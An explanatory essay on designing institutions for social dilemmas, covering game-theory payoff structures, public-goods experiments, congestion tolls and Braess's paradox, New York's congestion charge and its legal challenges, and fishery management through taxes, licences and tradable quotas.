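# Designing institutions that restore cooperation in social dilemmas: changing the rules and changing the payoffs

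## Social dilemmas and the two things a designer can change

A social dilemma is a situation in which choices that make sense for each person leave everyone worse off than cooperation would. Boats overfish the same waters, drivers crowd onto the same road at rush hour, and residents of a street each wait for a neighbour to pay for a streetlamp. Each person can cooperate, bearing a private cost for a larger benefit to the group, or defect, avoiding that cost. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have studied for decades how people get from the bad outcome to the good one. Much of their work concerns a designer, meaning anyone who can set the rules or payments under which others interact, such as a government, the owner of an online platform or the members of a village meeting.

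A designer can change the structure of a social dilemma or the incentives within it. A structural change alters who takes part, what they may do, what they know, how often they meet, or who owns and decides. An incentive is a payment or penalty that depends on what a person does, with the rest of the situation unchanged. For example, closing a street to cars is a structural change, while charging drivers to use it is an incentive. Social dilemmas come in several forms, and the form partly determines which approach is suitable.

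### Three games for two people

The best-known model of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for confessing. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting. Each suspect ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Confessing while the other stays silent ranks 4, silence by both ranks 3, confession by both ranks 2, and staying silent while the other confesses ranks 1. If the other suspect is silent, confessing gets 4 instead of 3. If the other confesses, it gets 2 instead of 1. Confession is therefore a dominant strategy, the best choice for a person whatever the others do. Both suspects end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Confession by both is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no one gains by changing only their own choice.

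Small changes to the ranking of payoffs produce quite different problems, as *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) shows by swapping payoffs two at a time. Swapping the best and second-best payoffs turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, also known as the stag hunt. Swapping the two worst payoffs turns it into the game of chicken. Making both swaps produces a game with no dilemma, which Bruns calls Concord.

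| Game (payoffs to one player) | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Only this player cooperates | Both defect | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both defect |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | One cooperates, the other defects |
| Concord | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Both cooperate |

In the assurance game, each player wants to cooperate if the other does. In the usual story, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch a rabbit alone. Neither is tempted to cheat, but a hunter who doubts that the other will stick with the stag will go for the rabbit. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each does best to swerve only if the other will not. The risks are a crash, which is the worst outcome for both, or a lopsided result in which the same driver always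 gives way. A designer who treats every dilemma as a prisoner's dilemma may spend money on rewards where a believable promise would have been enough.

If the ranks are treated as points, a penalty of 1.5 points for each defection in the prisoner's dilemma leaves a defector with 2.5 instead of 4 against a cooperator, and 0.5 instead of 2 against another defector. Cooperation, which earns 3 and 1 in those cases, is now dominant, and the game becomes Concord. Repetition, a structural change, has a weaker effect. If the players meet ten times on average without knowing which meeting will be the last, each can choose between always defecting and a copying plan of cooperating at first and then repeating the other player's last move. Two copiers earn 30 points each, and two defectors earn 20 each. When a defector meets a copier, the defector earns 22 and the copier 19. Those totals have the ranking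 of an assurance game, a result that Bruns takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Mutual cooperation is now stable, but so is mutual defection, so two players who distrust each other can keep defecting.

### Public goods and the running example

Most dilemmas that matter to a government involve more than two people, and many concern a public good or a common-pool resource. A public good, such as national defence or a radio signal, is something everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid, and one person's use does not reduce what is left for others. This tempts people to free-ride, which means enjoying the benefit without contributing to it. A common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground, is also hard to close to outsiders, but each unit that one person takes leaves less for the rest. Users are tempted to take too much because part of the damage falls on others. Economists call this an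 externality, an effect of one person's action on others that the person does not pay or get paid for.

*Public Goods* (Ledyard 1993), a survey of laboratory experiments on free-riding, describes a simple design. Four students receive $5 each and privately put any part of it into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. Each dollar given returns only 50 cents to the giver, so a student earns the most by giving nothing, whatever the others do. Yet all four would go home with $10 if everyone gave everything. In practice, the students usually contribute a total of $8 to $12 out of a possible $20, or 40% to 60%.

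Many later experiments use slightly different numbers, which will serve as a running example. Four people each have 20 tokens and can put any number of them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the four, regardless of what each gave. A person's payoff is 20, minus the tokens they gave, plus 0.4 times the total contributed. The table shows what happens when each person gives either all 20 tokens or none.

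| People who give 20 | Payoff to each giver | Payoff to each non-giver | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Full cooperation pays each person 32 and no cooperation pays 20, while a lone free-rider among three givers takes home 44. Economists call the 0.4 that a person gets back from each token the marginal per-capita return. Each token given therefore costs its giver 0.6, and a person who switches from giving everything to giving nothing gains 12 whatever the others do. The four players together receive 1.6 from each token given, so the group gains a net 0.6. With four people, the dilemma exists whenever the return lies between 0.25 and 1. Below 0.25, giving reduces the group's total, and above 1, each giver gains by giving.

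The level of giving in any one experiment should be interpreted with care because it may depend on the design. Ledyard counts at least twelve choices in the design with the envelopes, including the size of the group, whether the students may talk and whether they play once or ten times. For each choice, at least one experimenter had found a significant effect on giving. The firm result is that many people give something when giving nothing would pay them more.

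### From Hume's meadow to Hardin's pasture

David Hume described the problem in 1740. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part. But a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. Hume thought people could not change this tendency and could only change their situation, by appointing magistrates who have a direct interest in seeing the work done and the rules kept.

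Two papers published in 1954 gave the problem its modern form. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that overfishing happens because nobody owns the sea. Boats keep arriving as long as a trip covers its costs, until the cost of fishing equals the value of the catch and the surplus the fishery could have yielded is gone. Paul Samuelson's paper set out the condition for an efficient amount of a public good. His two-and-a-half-page theory drew strong criticism, according to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”* (2009), but public goods now appear in almost every economics textbook.

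Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that self-interested members of a large group will not organise to pursue a shared interest, even when all of them agree about the goal, contrary to what political scientists of the time commonly assumed. As a group grows, each member receives a smaller fraction of the total benefit, it becomes less likely that any one member or a handful will gain enough to provide the good without the others, and the costs of communicating, bargaining and running an organisation rise. Small groups can escape the problem. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would find it worthwhile to provide the good alone, as would happen in the four-person game if one player got back 1.2 tokens for each token given.

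The argument about shrinking fractions is weaker for a pure public good than for a prize that members divide. A street lamp lights one resident's door equally well with four neighbours or forty. Olson conceded in a footnote that a member who would buy a very cheap good alone would still buy it after millions of others had joined, though the amount would be a tiny part of what the larger group should want. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reports in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000) that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Students who give half their money contradict that thesis as a general description of people, but they are weaker evidence against Olson's own claim, because they were in groups of four and he exempted small groups.

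Olson's remedy was the "selective incentive", a reward or punishment given to each member individually, depending on whether they contribute. It has to be worth more to a person than their share of the cost. In the running example it must exceed 0.6 per token, or 12 tokens for someone who gives everything. Olson used the idea to explain why labour unions press for compulsory membership. Every worker in the plant receives the higher wages, so the wage gain alone gives no one a reason to pay dues.

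The most famous version is the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 *Science* essay, *The Tragedy of the Commons*. Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. Each herder keeps all the proceeds from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin wrote. The pasture was an analogy for his main subject, which, as *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* (Karpoff, 2021) stresses, was human population growth on a finite planet. Hardin inferred that people must give up the freedom to have as many children as they choose. He mentioned private property as a way to avert the tragedy on a pasture, but the essay emphasized coercion.

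Karpoff, an economist, thinks the problem Hardin described comes from non-exclusive rights, meaning that no user can keep another out, rather than from freedom or crowding. Even without population pressure, two boats racing for the best fishing spot can waste part of what the fish are worth. Someone who blames missing rights will want to assign rights and let people trade them, whereas those who blame freedom and numbers will favor detailed regulations.

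Karpoff's argument is more convincing, since Hardin's own story depends on the pasture being "open to all". But a group can also hold exclusive rights. The resource economists Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975) complained that their colleagues had confused common property with unrestricted access, when institutions based on common property had managed natural resources well for much of history. Ostrom later documented villages that ran their own pastures, forests and irrigation systems without a private owner or a state regulator.

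### Changing the rules and changing the payoffs

In *Social Dilemmas* (1998), the sociologist Peter Kollock divided solutions into three kinds. Motivational solutions rely on people who care to some degree about how others fare. Strategic solutions assume self-interest and leave the game unchanged. They work because players can influence one another, for instance by cooperating only with those who cooperated last time. Structural solutions change the game itself. Kollock and Bruns both count changes to the payoffs as structural, so changing the rules and changing the payoffs are both structural solutions in their wide sense. Rules and payments are still worth separating because they make different demands on a designer and fail in different ways. Changing either one also affects motives and strategies. More frequent meetings let people return favours, and a payment can weaken people's other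 reasons to cooperate, which economists call crowding out.

The distinction between changing the rules and changing the payoffs is not sharp. Suppose the four players sign an enforceable contract under which anyone who holds tokens back pays 0.7 for each one. The contract is a new rule, because the players could not sign one before, but it works by changing the payoffs. A lone free-rider now ends up with 30 instead of 44, which is less than the 32 from giving everything. In the example with ten meetings, no money changes hands, yet the totals that the players compare are different. It helps to ask which part of an institution changes behaviour. The old payoffs return as soon as the court stops enforcing the contract, whereas a wall across a street keeps cars out with no one watching.

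Ledyard draws a related distinction between the environment and the institution. The environment is what the analyst takes as given: the people, their preferences, their resources and what each of them knows. The institution specifies who communicates with whom and who acts when. A benevolent designer who knew the whole environment could announce the best outcome. In practice, the information is scattered among people who may gain by hiding it, and people may refuse to follow even a correct instruction. Starting from these two obstacles, we can ask five questions to judge an institution.

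1. What must the designer know? To set a toll, a city has to estimate the delay that one more car causes. To punish free-riders, someone has to see who gave what.

2. Who pays? A bonus of 0.6 for each token given would cost 48 tokens once all four players gave everything, and 48 tokens is the entire gain from cooperation (128 against 80). A fine of the same size collects nothing when everyone complies, though someone still has to watch. If the players do the watching themselves, each may leave the cost of enforcement to the others, which economists call second-order free-riding. A scheme has budget balance if the payments inside it add up to zero, so that no money has to come in from outside or be thrown away.

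3. Will people join? Voluntary participation holds if nobody would do better by staying out. A government can often compel people to take part. A charity or a group of countries usually cannot, and its scheme has to be worth joining.

4. Does welfare rise, or only cooperation? Welfare is the group's total payoff after subtracting the costs of the institution itself. Four players who each give 10 tokens earn 104 in total. An inspector who raises giving to 18 tokens each lifts the total to 123.2, but if the inspector costs 25 tokens the group is left with 98.2, less than it had without an inspector.

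5. What happens when people adapt? Drivers find side streets, boat owners buy bigger engines, and people who once helped out of duty may start to treat a fine as a price.

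## Road congestion: tolls, closed roads and New York's charge

A driver who joins a busy road puts up with the traffic but does not bear the delay that their own car adds to everyone else's trip. Suppose a road takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, so that 2,000 cars need 20 minutes each. One more car adds a hundredth of a minute, or 0.6 seconds, to every trip. That is too little for any one driver to notice, but it adds up to 20 minutes across all 2,000. The new driver considers only the length of their own trip and ignores this delay to others.

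In 1920 the English economist Arthur Pigou discussed a corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they impose on others. On a road, that harm is the extra delay that one more car causes to each of the others, multiplied by the number of cars. If a trip takes t(x) minutes when x cars use the road, the toll is x · t′(x), where t′(x) is the rate at which the trip lengthens as traffic grows. Drivers who face this toll have to weigh the delay they cause as well as their own time, and will travel only if the trip is worth both. The toll is a price for using the road, not a fine for wrongdoing. To set it, the city needs to know how traffic affects speed, but not who the drivers are or why they travel.

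### Braess's paradox

Each morning 4,000 cars drive from a suburb to a city. The northern route starts on a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and ends on a wide road, which takes 45 minutes however many cars use it. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Drivers split evenly between the routes, because anyone on the slower route would switch. Each narrow road carries 2,000 cars, so every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

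The city then opens a free shortcut, with negligible travel time, from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. Drivers can now take both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it, and a wide road always takes 45, so taking the shortcut is a dominant strategy. Everyone takes it, and every trip now lasts 80 minutes, 15 minutes longer than before. This result is known as Braess's paradox, after the German mathematician Dietrich Braess. Closing the shortcut brings the trip back to 65 minutes.

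Total travel time is lowest when the shortcut stays open but only 500 cars use it, with the other 3,500 split evenly between the two routes. Each narrow road then carries 2,250 cars and takes 22.5 minutes. The 500 drivers on the shortcut need 45 minutes and the others need 67.5, for an average of 64.7 minutes, which is 19 seconds less than with the shortcut closed. Without intervention, more drivers would take the shortcut because it saves 22.5 minutes. A toll worth 22.5 minutes of a driver's time removes that advantage.

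| Toll on the shortcut, in minutes of a driver's time | Cars on the shortcut | Average travel time (minutes) | Each driver's cost, toll included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 80 | 85 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 72.5 | 80 |
| 22.5 | 500 | 64.7 | 67.5 |
| 25 or more, or shortcut closed | 0 | 65 | 65 |

A toll of 5 doesn't persuade any drivers to avoid the shortcut and only makes the trip more expensive. Drivers are better off than with no toll only if the toll exceeds 10. A toll of 22.5 minimizes average travel time, but each driver's total cost is still 67.5. Those who skip the shortcut spend 67.5 minutes on the road, and those who use it spend 45 minutes and pay 22.5. If drivers don't benefit from the toll revenue, they would prefer the city to close the shortcut.

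Pigou's rule would put the toll on the narrow roads, where the congestion is. With 2,250 cars on each, and a hundredth of a minute of delay per extra car, the toll on each road is worth 22.5 minutes of a driver's time. A driver on the northern or southern route spends 67.5 minutes and pays 22.5, while a driver on the shortcut spends 45 minutes and pays 45, so both bear a total of 90. The traffic pattern is the same as with the single toll on the shortcut, because drivers respond only to the difference in tolls between routes, which is again 22.5. But the city collects nine times as much, and each driver is 10 minutes worse off than when the shortcut was free and jammed.

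The city also has to base the toll on the traffic it wants. When the roads are jammed with 4,000 cars on each, one more car causes 40 minutes of delay, and a toll equal to that delay would empty the shortcut.

### What happens to the money

The cost of 90 includes the toll, which the city can return, so it overstates what drivers as a group have lost. The city in the example collects the equivalent of 25.3 minutes per driver. If it shares this equally among all 4,000, each driver's cost falls from 90 to 64.7, which is the average travel time and the lowest cost possible. The refund must not depend on how a person drives, because returning to each driver exactly what that driver had paid would cancel the toll and bring back the jam. Economists call this equal refund a lump-sum payment, and it gives the scheme budget balance. The example ignores the cost of collecting and refunding the money.

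Refunds are not always possible, because the people who pay may be hard to identify or the government may want to spend the money elsewhere. Some burdens that steer people's behaviour, such as the time drivers lose at a deliberately slow traffic light, cannot be refunded.

In *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005) counted each driver's cost as travel time plus toll and studied networks where the delay on every road is a straight-line function of traffic, as in the example. They proved that no set of tolls on such a network can give drivers a lower cost than closing the best choice of roads. The best tolls also do no worse than closures, since a high enough toll closes a road. In the example both methods reach 65. They also proved that full Pigouvian tolls never lower drivers' cost on these networks if the money is not returned. In the example, those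 tolls raise it from 80 to 90.

The table shows why the first theorem holds. From a toll of 5 up to a toll of 25, each extra minute of toll lowers every driver's cost by one minute, because it pushes cars off the narrow roads. With straight-line delays, each extra minute of toll has the same effect as long as every route stays in use. So if raising the toll a little helps, raising it further helps more, until no one uses the road. If lowering it a little helps, lowering it all the way to zero helps more.

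The theorem assumes that all drivers have the same start and destination, the number of trips is fixed, no driver affects traffic alone, and everyone trades time for money at the same rate. Its most important assumption is that delays rise in a straight line with traffic. For example, the same layout could have 2,000 cars and roads that jam suddenly. A narrow road flows freely with up to 1,500 cars and takes an hour with 2,000. A wide road takes an hour with up to 500 cars and two hours with a few more.

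- With the shortcut free, all 2,000 cars use both narrow roads and need two hours.
- With the shortcut closed, 1,000 cars take each route, the wide roads jam, and the trip again takes two hours.
- With a toll worth one hour, 1,000 cars pay it and 500 take each of the other routes. No road jams, and every driver's cost is one hour.

The toll halves the cost because it can hold traffic just below the point at which a road jams, while a closure sends all the traffic somewhere else. This example is the smallest case of a construction by Cole and colleagues, who showed that in a network with n junctions, tolls can outperform the best closures by a factor of n/2, rounded down. They designed these networks to be extreme, but real roads also slow down sharply once they are nearly full, so I don't expect the straight-line theorem to settle whether a given city should toll its roads or close some of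 them.

### Finding the right roads and the right tolls

Even if closing roads is the right approach, it is hard to work out which ones to close. A network with 30 candidate roads has more than a billion possible combinations of closures. Cole and colleagues showed that no efficient method can guarantee a result within a factor smaller than 4/3 of the best, even when the delay on each road rises in a straight line with traffic. The result assumes that P and NP differ, the standard conjecture that some problems whose answers are quick to check cannot be solved quickly. They proved it for tolls, and it carries over to closures because the best tolls and the best closures are equally good on these networks.

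The figure of 4/3 is discouraging because a planner can already guarantee it by doing nothing. On a network with straight-line delays, drivers who choose their own routes never need more than 4/3 of the lowest possible total time. The example comes close to this limit, and would reach it if the wide roads took 40 minutes instead of 45, because the shortcut would then raise the trip from 60 minutes to 80. These are worst cases, however. A planner with traffic counts and a simulation may well find a good closure on a real map, but has no guarantee that there isn't a much better one.

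Tolls can also make traffic worse when the city does not know how drivers value their time. In *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, Brown and Marden (2019) showed this for a planner who sets tolls road by road without knowing how strongly different drivers respond to money. If the networks are complex enough and the drivers varied enough, any tolling rule that improves traffic on one network must make it worse on another. Safe rules exist for the simplest networks, where the routes run side by side and never meet, and they are a generalised version of Pigou's. A city that distrusts its own estimates could limit the number of cars instead, as some governments limit the catch of fish.

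Practical tolls are also cruder than Pigou's. A city usually draws a line around its centre and charges everyone who crosses it the same amount, whatever road they take and however bad the traffic is. *For Whom the Bridge Tolls* (Tarduno, 2022) uses toll records from California to estimate the best charge for zones in three American cities. Some drivers avoid the charge by shifting to other roads or hours, which then become more congested, so the best flat charge is lower than the cost that a trip into the zone imposes on others.

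### New York's charge

The economist William Vickrey first proposed a charge for Manhattan in the 1950s, about seventy years before New York adopted one. Congress blocked a plan in 1977, and another failed in the state Assembly in 2008. The state authorised a scheme in 2019. The board of the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's subways and buses, approved a charge of $15, but Governor Kathy Hochul paused the scheme in June 2024 and revived it that November at $9.

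The charge began on 5 January 2025. Drivers of passenger cars pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street between 5am and 9pm on weekdays or 9am and 9pm on weekends, and 75% less at other hours. Truck drivers pay more. Taxi passengers pay $0.75 a trip and ridesharing passengers $1.50. The car rate is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough evaluation so far. It uses anonymised trip data from Google Maps, where several of the researchers work. Traffic speeds up in many cities in January and February, so simply comparing New York before and after the charge would mislead. The researchers instead estimated what would have happened without the charge using a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other large cities that had tracked New York closely before the charge began.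 In the first version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), the comparison cities for traffic were Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore. Average weekday speeds in the zone had risen by 18%, from 8.2 to 9.7 miles per hour, and the researchers estimated that the charge had raised speeds by 15%.

The 2026 version estimates that speeds in the zone rose by 11% over the whole period, with a 15% increase in the first four months and 10% afterwards. Cook and colleagues think that some drivers came back once they learned that the roads were faster. Such adaptation is to be expected, but returning drivers still pay the charge, so the gain shrinks without disappearing. A new lane, by contrast, is free to use and can fill up until the old speed returns.

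Traffic also fell in the first year of New York's charge, with 27 million fewer vehicles entering the zone, a drop of 11%, according to *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026). The charge did more than a toll can do in Braess's example, where the number of trips is fixed and a toll can help only by moving cars between routes.

### Faster trips for people who do not pay

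Before the launch, the main worry was that drivers would go around the zone and congest other areas. Columbia Business School's *NYC's Gridlock* recounts that the MTA's own environmental study predicted Manhattan traffic would fall only because through trips would divert around the island, possibly adding traffic and pollution in the Bronx, Staten Island, Long Island and New Jersey. Economists surveyed before the launch were mostly unsure whether traffic just outside the zone would rise.

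Cook and colleagues found the opposite. Speeds rose most on roads where the largest share of drivers used to continue into the zone. Those roads should also lose the most traffic. If half the cars on a road are bound for the zone and trips to the zone fall by 10%, that road should lose 5% of its cars. On roads where at least 80% of drivers were heading for the zone, such as the Lincoln and Holland tunnels, speeds rose by 6.4%. Where the share was below 20%, they rose by 1% to 1.5% on highways and main roads.

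| Trip by private car | Pays the charge? | Change in average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Into the zone | Yes | +3.7% |
| Within the zone | No | +4% |
| Out of the zone | No | +6.2% |
| Entirely outside the zone | No | +0.4% to +1.9% |

The speed gain depends heavily on how full a road already was. The Queensboro Bridge and the Holland Tunnel lost similar shares of their traffic, but the first version of the study reported that speeds rose by over 5 miles per hour more on the bridge, because it had been so full that a few extra cars slowed everyone down. The straight-line theorem does not apply to roads like this.

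Estimates of the effect outside the zone have changed considerably as data came in. After two months, Cook and colleagues estimated that speeds had risen by 16% on the roads leading most directly into the zone and fallen by 2.5% within the Bronx. A later set of slides, with data up to June 2025, reported faster roads in the Bronx as well. The direction of the effect now looks fairly secure, but the size of a 1% change across the metropolitan area is much less certain because it depends on how well five other cities represent New York.

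Cook and colleagues found no detectable change in fine-particle pollution, in spending at shops and restaurants or in the number of people on foot in the zone. However, *Congestion pricing is working in New York City* (Harvey, 2025) reported on a study that found cleaner air across all five boroughs. Cook and colleagues had only about two dozen sensors inside the zone and described their early estimates as imprecise, so their result does not rule out a modest improvement in air quality.

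The result on spending depends on which places are compared with Manhattan. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* points out that other cities differ from Manhattan in density, transit and the hours at which people travel. Comparing Manhattan with the rest of New York avoids that problem, but the charge affects the rest of New York too. The estimated effect on Manhattan's economy can change from harm to benefit depending on how researchers handle this. The safest conclusion is that the charge has not caused an obvious, large drop in shopping.

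In *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) compared places on either side of the 60th Street boundary and found quicker ambulance responses inside the zone, with little sign of slower ones just outside it. They argue that the usual accounts of costs and benefits leave out this benefit.

### Who bears the cost

Drivers who pay the charge are, on average, worse off if the benefits of spending the revenue are left out. *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, in a 2025 draft, calculates this for private cars on an average day, valuing an hour of travel time at $40.

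| | Tolled trips | Untolled trips |
|---|---|---|
| Trips per day | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
| Hours saved per day | 12,780 | 89,930 |
| Average charge | $7.90 | none |
| Gain to drivers per day | –$1.7 million | +$3.6 million |

A driver pays $7.90 for a tolled trip that is 2.8 minutes faster, a saving worth under $2 at $40 an hour. The driver comes out ahead only if they value an hour at more than $169. The January 2026 version of *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* lowered this threshold to $153 and estimated that drivers as a whole gained at least $14.3 million a week. That gain is the sum of a huge number of tiny savings. Gizmodo's *Turns Out Congestion Pricing Has Been Good for Drivers in the Suburbs* reported that the average trip outside the zone is about eight seconds faster. It is debatable whether eight seconds is worth anything to a person, and if it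 is not, the total gain is much smaller than estimated.

The break-even figure makes the charge look somewhat worse than it is, because it covers only the trip in. The same commuter also drives home 6.2% faster, but that saving is counted under untolled trips.

Critics of the charge say that it falls hardest on people with low incomes. Cook and colleagues found that speeds rose by similar amounts in neighbourhoods of every income level, and that trips into the zone became faster for every income group. These findings don't answer the objection, because they measure the benefits to drivers and not what drivers pay. On the figures above, a driver who values an hour at $20 loses about $7 on a tolled trip, and one who values it at $40 loses about $6. These losses are similar in dollars but very different as a share of income. Low-income residents get a 50% discount, but only after their first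 ten trips in a month. The number of people the objection covers depends on how many low-income commuters drive into Manhattan, since most of the city travels by train or bus.

How the city spends the money therefore matters a great deal. According to Earthjustice, an environmental law group that supported the charge in court, the MTA reported more than $550 million in net revenue in the first year, which supports $15 billion of transit projects such as station elevators and an extension of the Second Avenue subway. In the theory, an equal refund fully compensates the people who pay the toll. New York instead spends the money on public transport, which helps a commuter who has switched to the subway but does little for one who still drives in from a suburb with no train.

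Carpooling also lowers the charge per person. New York charges by the car, so four people who share one pay $2.25 each. *Congestion pricing, carpooling, and commuter welfare* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2023) uses a model of rush-hour traffic to show that tolls and carpooling work much better together than separately, and that together they can leave commuters better off even if the government keeps the revenue.

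### Stockholm, public opinion and the courts

Stockholm tried a similar charge in 2006. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) cites studies in which traffic fell by a double-digit percentage there and in London, Milan and Singapore. London's charge also reduced traffic on the free roads leading into the centre, while Milan's increased it on roads outside the zone that drivers could use instead.

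Only 36% of Stockholm residents supported the city's congestion charge before it began, but 66% did a year later, according to the first version of the New York study. In New York, 29% of residents were in favour in December 2024, a month before the charge started, and support has risen since. One explanation is that people can easily picture paying $9 but struggle to picture the roads once everyone else pays too. If so, a vote held before a trial will tend to reject a charge that many of the same voters would keep after trying it.

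New York's charge has also been disputed in court. In February 2025, six weeks after the launch, the federal transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, moved to withdraw the approval the scheme needed, and the MTA sued. On 3 March 2026 Judge Lewis Liman ruled that the department had no authority to rescind its approval on its own, as Marcelo (2026) reported in *New York’s congestion toll into Manhattan upheld by a federal judge*. He called the decision "arbitrary and capricious" but did not bar future attempts, according to 6sqft's *Congestion pricing lives on* (2026). The government appealed in June. Its lawyers now argue that an agency can reconsider an approval whenever its priorities change, Colon (2026) wrote in *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*.

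Two suburban counties, Orange and Rockland, brought a separate case. Orange County argued that driving is often the only practical way for its residents to reach Manhattan, which turns the objection about who pays into a legal claim. On 13 July 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the charge does not unconstitutionally restrict the right to travel, according to Courthouse News' *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*.

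On 18 November 2026, while its appeal was still pending, the federal government offered $100 million in grants to help other large cities manage traffic. The money can pay for charges like New York's, according to Nessen (2026) in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*.

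## Fisheries: catch limits and tradable quotas

A boat that joins a fishing ground leaves fewer fish for the others, much as an extra car slows other drivers on a busy road. But a traffic jam clears within hours, while a depleted stock can take years to recover, because the fish that were caught would have bred.

### Why open access leaves no profit

The standard model of a fishery, the Gordon-Schaefer model, combines the economics in Gordon's 1954 paper with a growth curve used by the biologist Milner Schaefer. Without fishing, a stock of X tonnes grows by rX(1 − X/K) tonnes a year, where K is the largest stock the waters can support and r is the yearly growth rate of a very small stock. Growth is slow when few fish are left to breed and when the waters are nearly full. If E boats fish all year, they catch qEX tonnes, where q is the share of the stock that one boat catches.

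Suppose r = 0.4, K = 1,000 tonnes and q = 0.01. Fish sell for 10 per tonne, and a boat costs 20 a year, which includes a normal living for its owner and crew. The stock settles where the yearly catch equals yearly growth. Setting qEX equal to rX(1 − X/K) gives X = K(1 − qE/r), or 1,000 − 25E, so each extra boat lowers the stock by 25 tonnes.

A boat catches 1% of the stock X, so it earns 0.1X, which is more than its cost of 20 as long as the stock is above 200 tonnes. Under open access, boats keep arriving until the stock falls to 200 tonnes, which happens with 32 boats. Together they land 64 tonnes and earn 640, which equals their total cost.

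Total profit with E boats is 80E − 2.5E². This is a symmetrical curve that equals zero at 0 and 32 boats, so profit peaks halfway between, at 16. The most profitable fleet is always half the open-access fleet if price and cost per boat are constant. With 16 boats the stock is 600 tonnes, the profit is 640, or 40 per boat, and the catch is 96 tonnes, 50% more than with 32 boats.

A 17th boat would still join if it could. It would lower the stock to 575 tonnes, catch 5.75 tonnes and make a profit of 37.5. Each of the other 16 boats would catch a quarter of a tonne less, reducing their combined profit by 40.

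Twenty boats would land 100 tonnes a year, the most this stock can sustain, but 16 boats would make more profit because the four extra boats cost 80 and bring in only 40. The model also leaves out the time the stock takes to recover. If half of the 32 boats left tomorrow, the other 16 would still catch only 2 tonnes each and make no profit until the stock recovered.

### Five rules for the same fishery

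A landing tax is a corrective tax, like Pigou's toll, on each tonne brought ashore. With a tax of 6.67 per tonne, fishers keep 3.33. A boat then breaks even only when the stock is 600 tonnes, so 16 boats remain. The government collects 640, the fishery's whole profit, and the remaining owners earn no more than they did under open access. The government could refund the money as a lump sum, but owners who doubt that it will do so have good reason to oppose the tax.

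If the government issues 16 licences instead, the owners keep the profit, but each has a reason to fish harder. Suppose a bigger engine and larger nets cost an extra 10 a year and double what a boat catches from a given stock. An owner who upgrades alone raises their profit from 40 to 85. Upgrading is a dominant strategy, and once everyone upgrades, the 16 boats have the fishing power of 32. The stock falls back to 200 tonnes, and each owner makes a profit of 10.

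A shorter season fails in a different way. If the government halves the season and leaves entry open, each boat catches half as much in a year but costs the same to own, so fishing is profitable only when the stock is above 400 tonnes. The stock doubles compared with open access, and the catch rises to 96 tonnes, but 48 boats share that catch, and the cost of the extra boats cancels the entire gain.

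A total catch limit closes the fishery once the fleet has landed a set amount. A limit of 96 tonnes can keep the stock at 600 tonnes, but it does not decide who catches the fish. Boats join until 48 of them land 2 tonnes each, just enough to pay for a boat. They reach the limit in four months and sit idle for the other eight. In this race to fish, as economists call it, whatever one crew lands leaves less for the others, so crews buy faster boats, go out in bad weather and flood the market.

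Dividing the limit into individual shares removes the reason to race, because a rival who lands fish early no longer reduces what anyone else may land later. Suppose each of the 32 original owners receives 3 tonnes. An owner who fishes that amount makes 10. If one owner leases their share to another, a single boat lands all 6 tonnes, and the two owners together make 40 instead of 20. Trade continues until 16 boats are left, when a tonne of quota leases for 6.67, the same as the landing tax. Every original owner then earns 20 a year, whether they fish or stay ashore.

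| Rule | Boats | Stock (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) | Owners' profit | Government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 32 | 200 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Landing tax of 6.67 | 16 | 600 | 96 | 0 | 640 |
| 16 licences, ordinary boats | 16 | 600 | 96 | 640 | 0 |
| 16 licences, upgraded boats | 16 | 200 | 64 | 160 | 0 |
| Half season, open entry | 48 | 400 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Catch limit of 96 tonnes | 48 | 600 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
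| Same limit in tradable shares | 16 | 600 | 96 | 640 | 0 |

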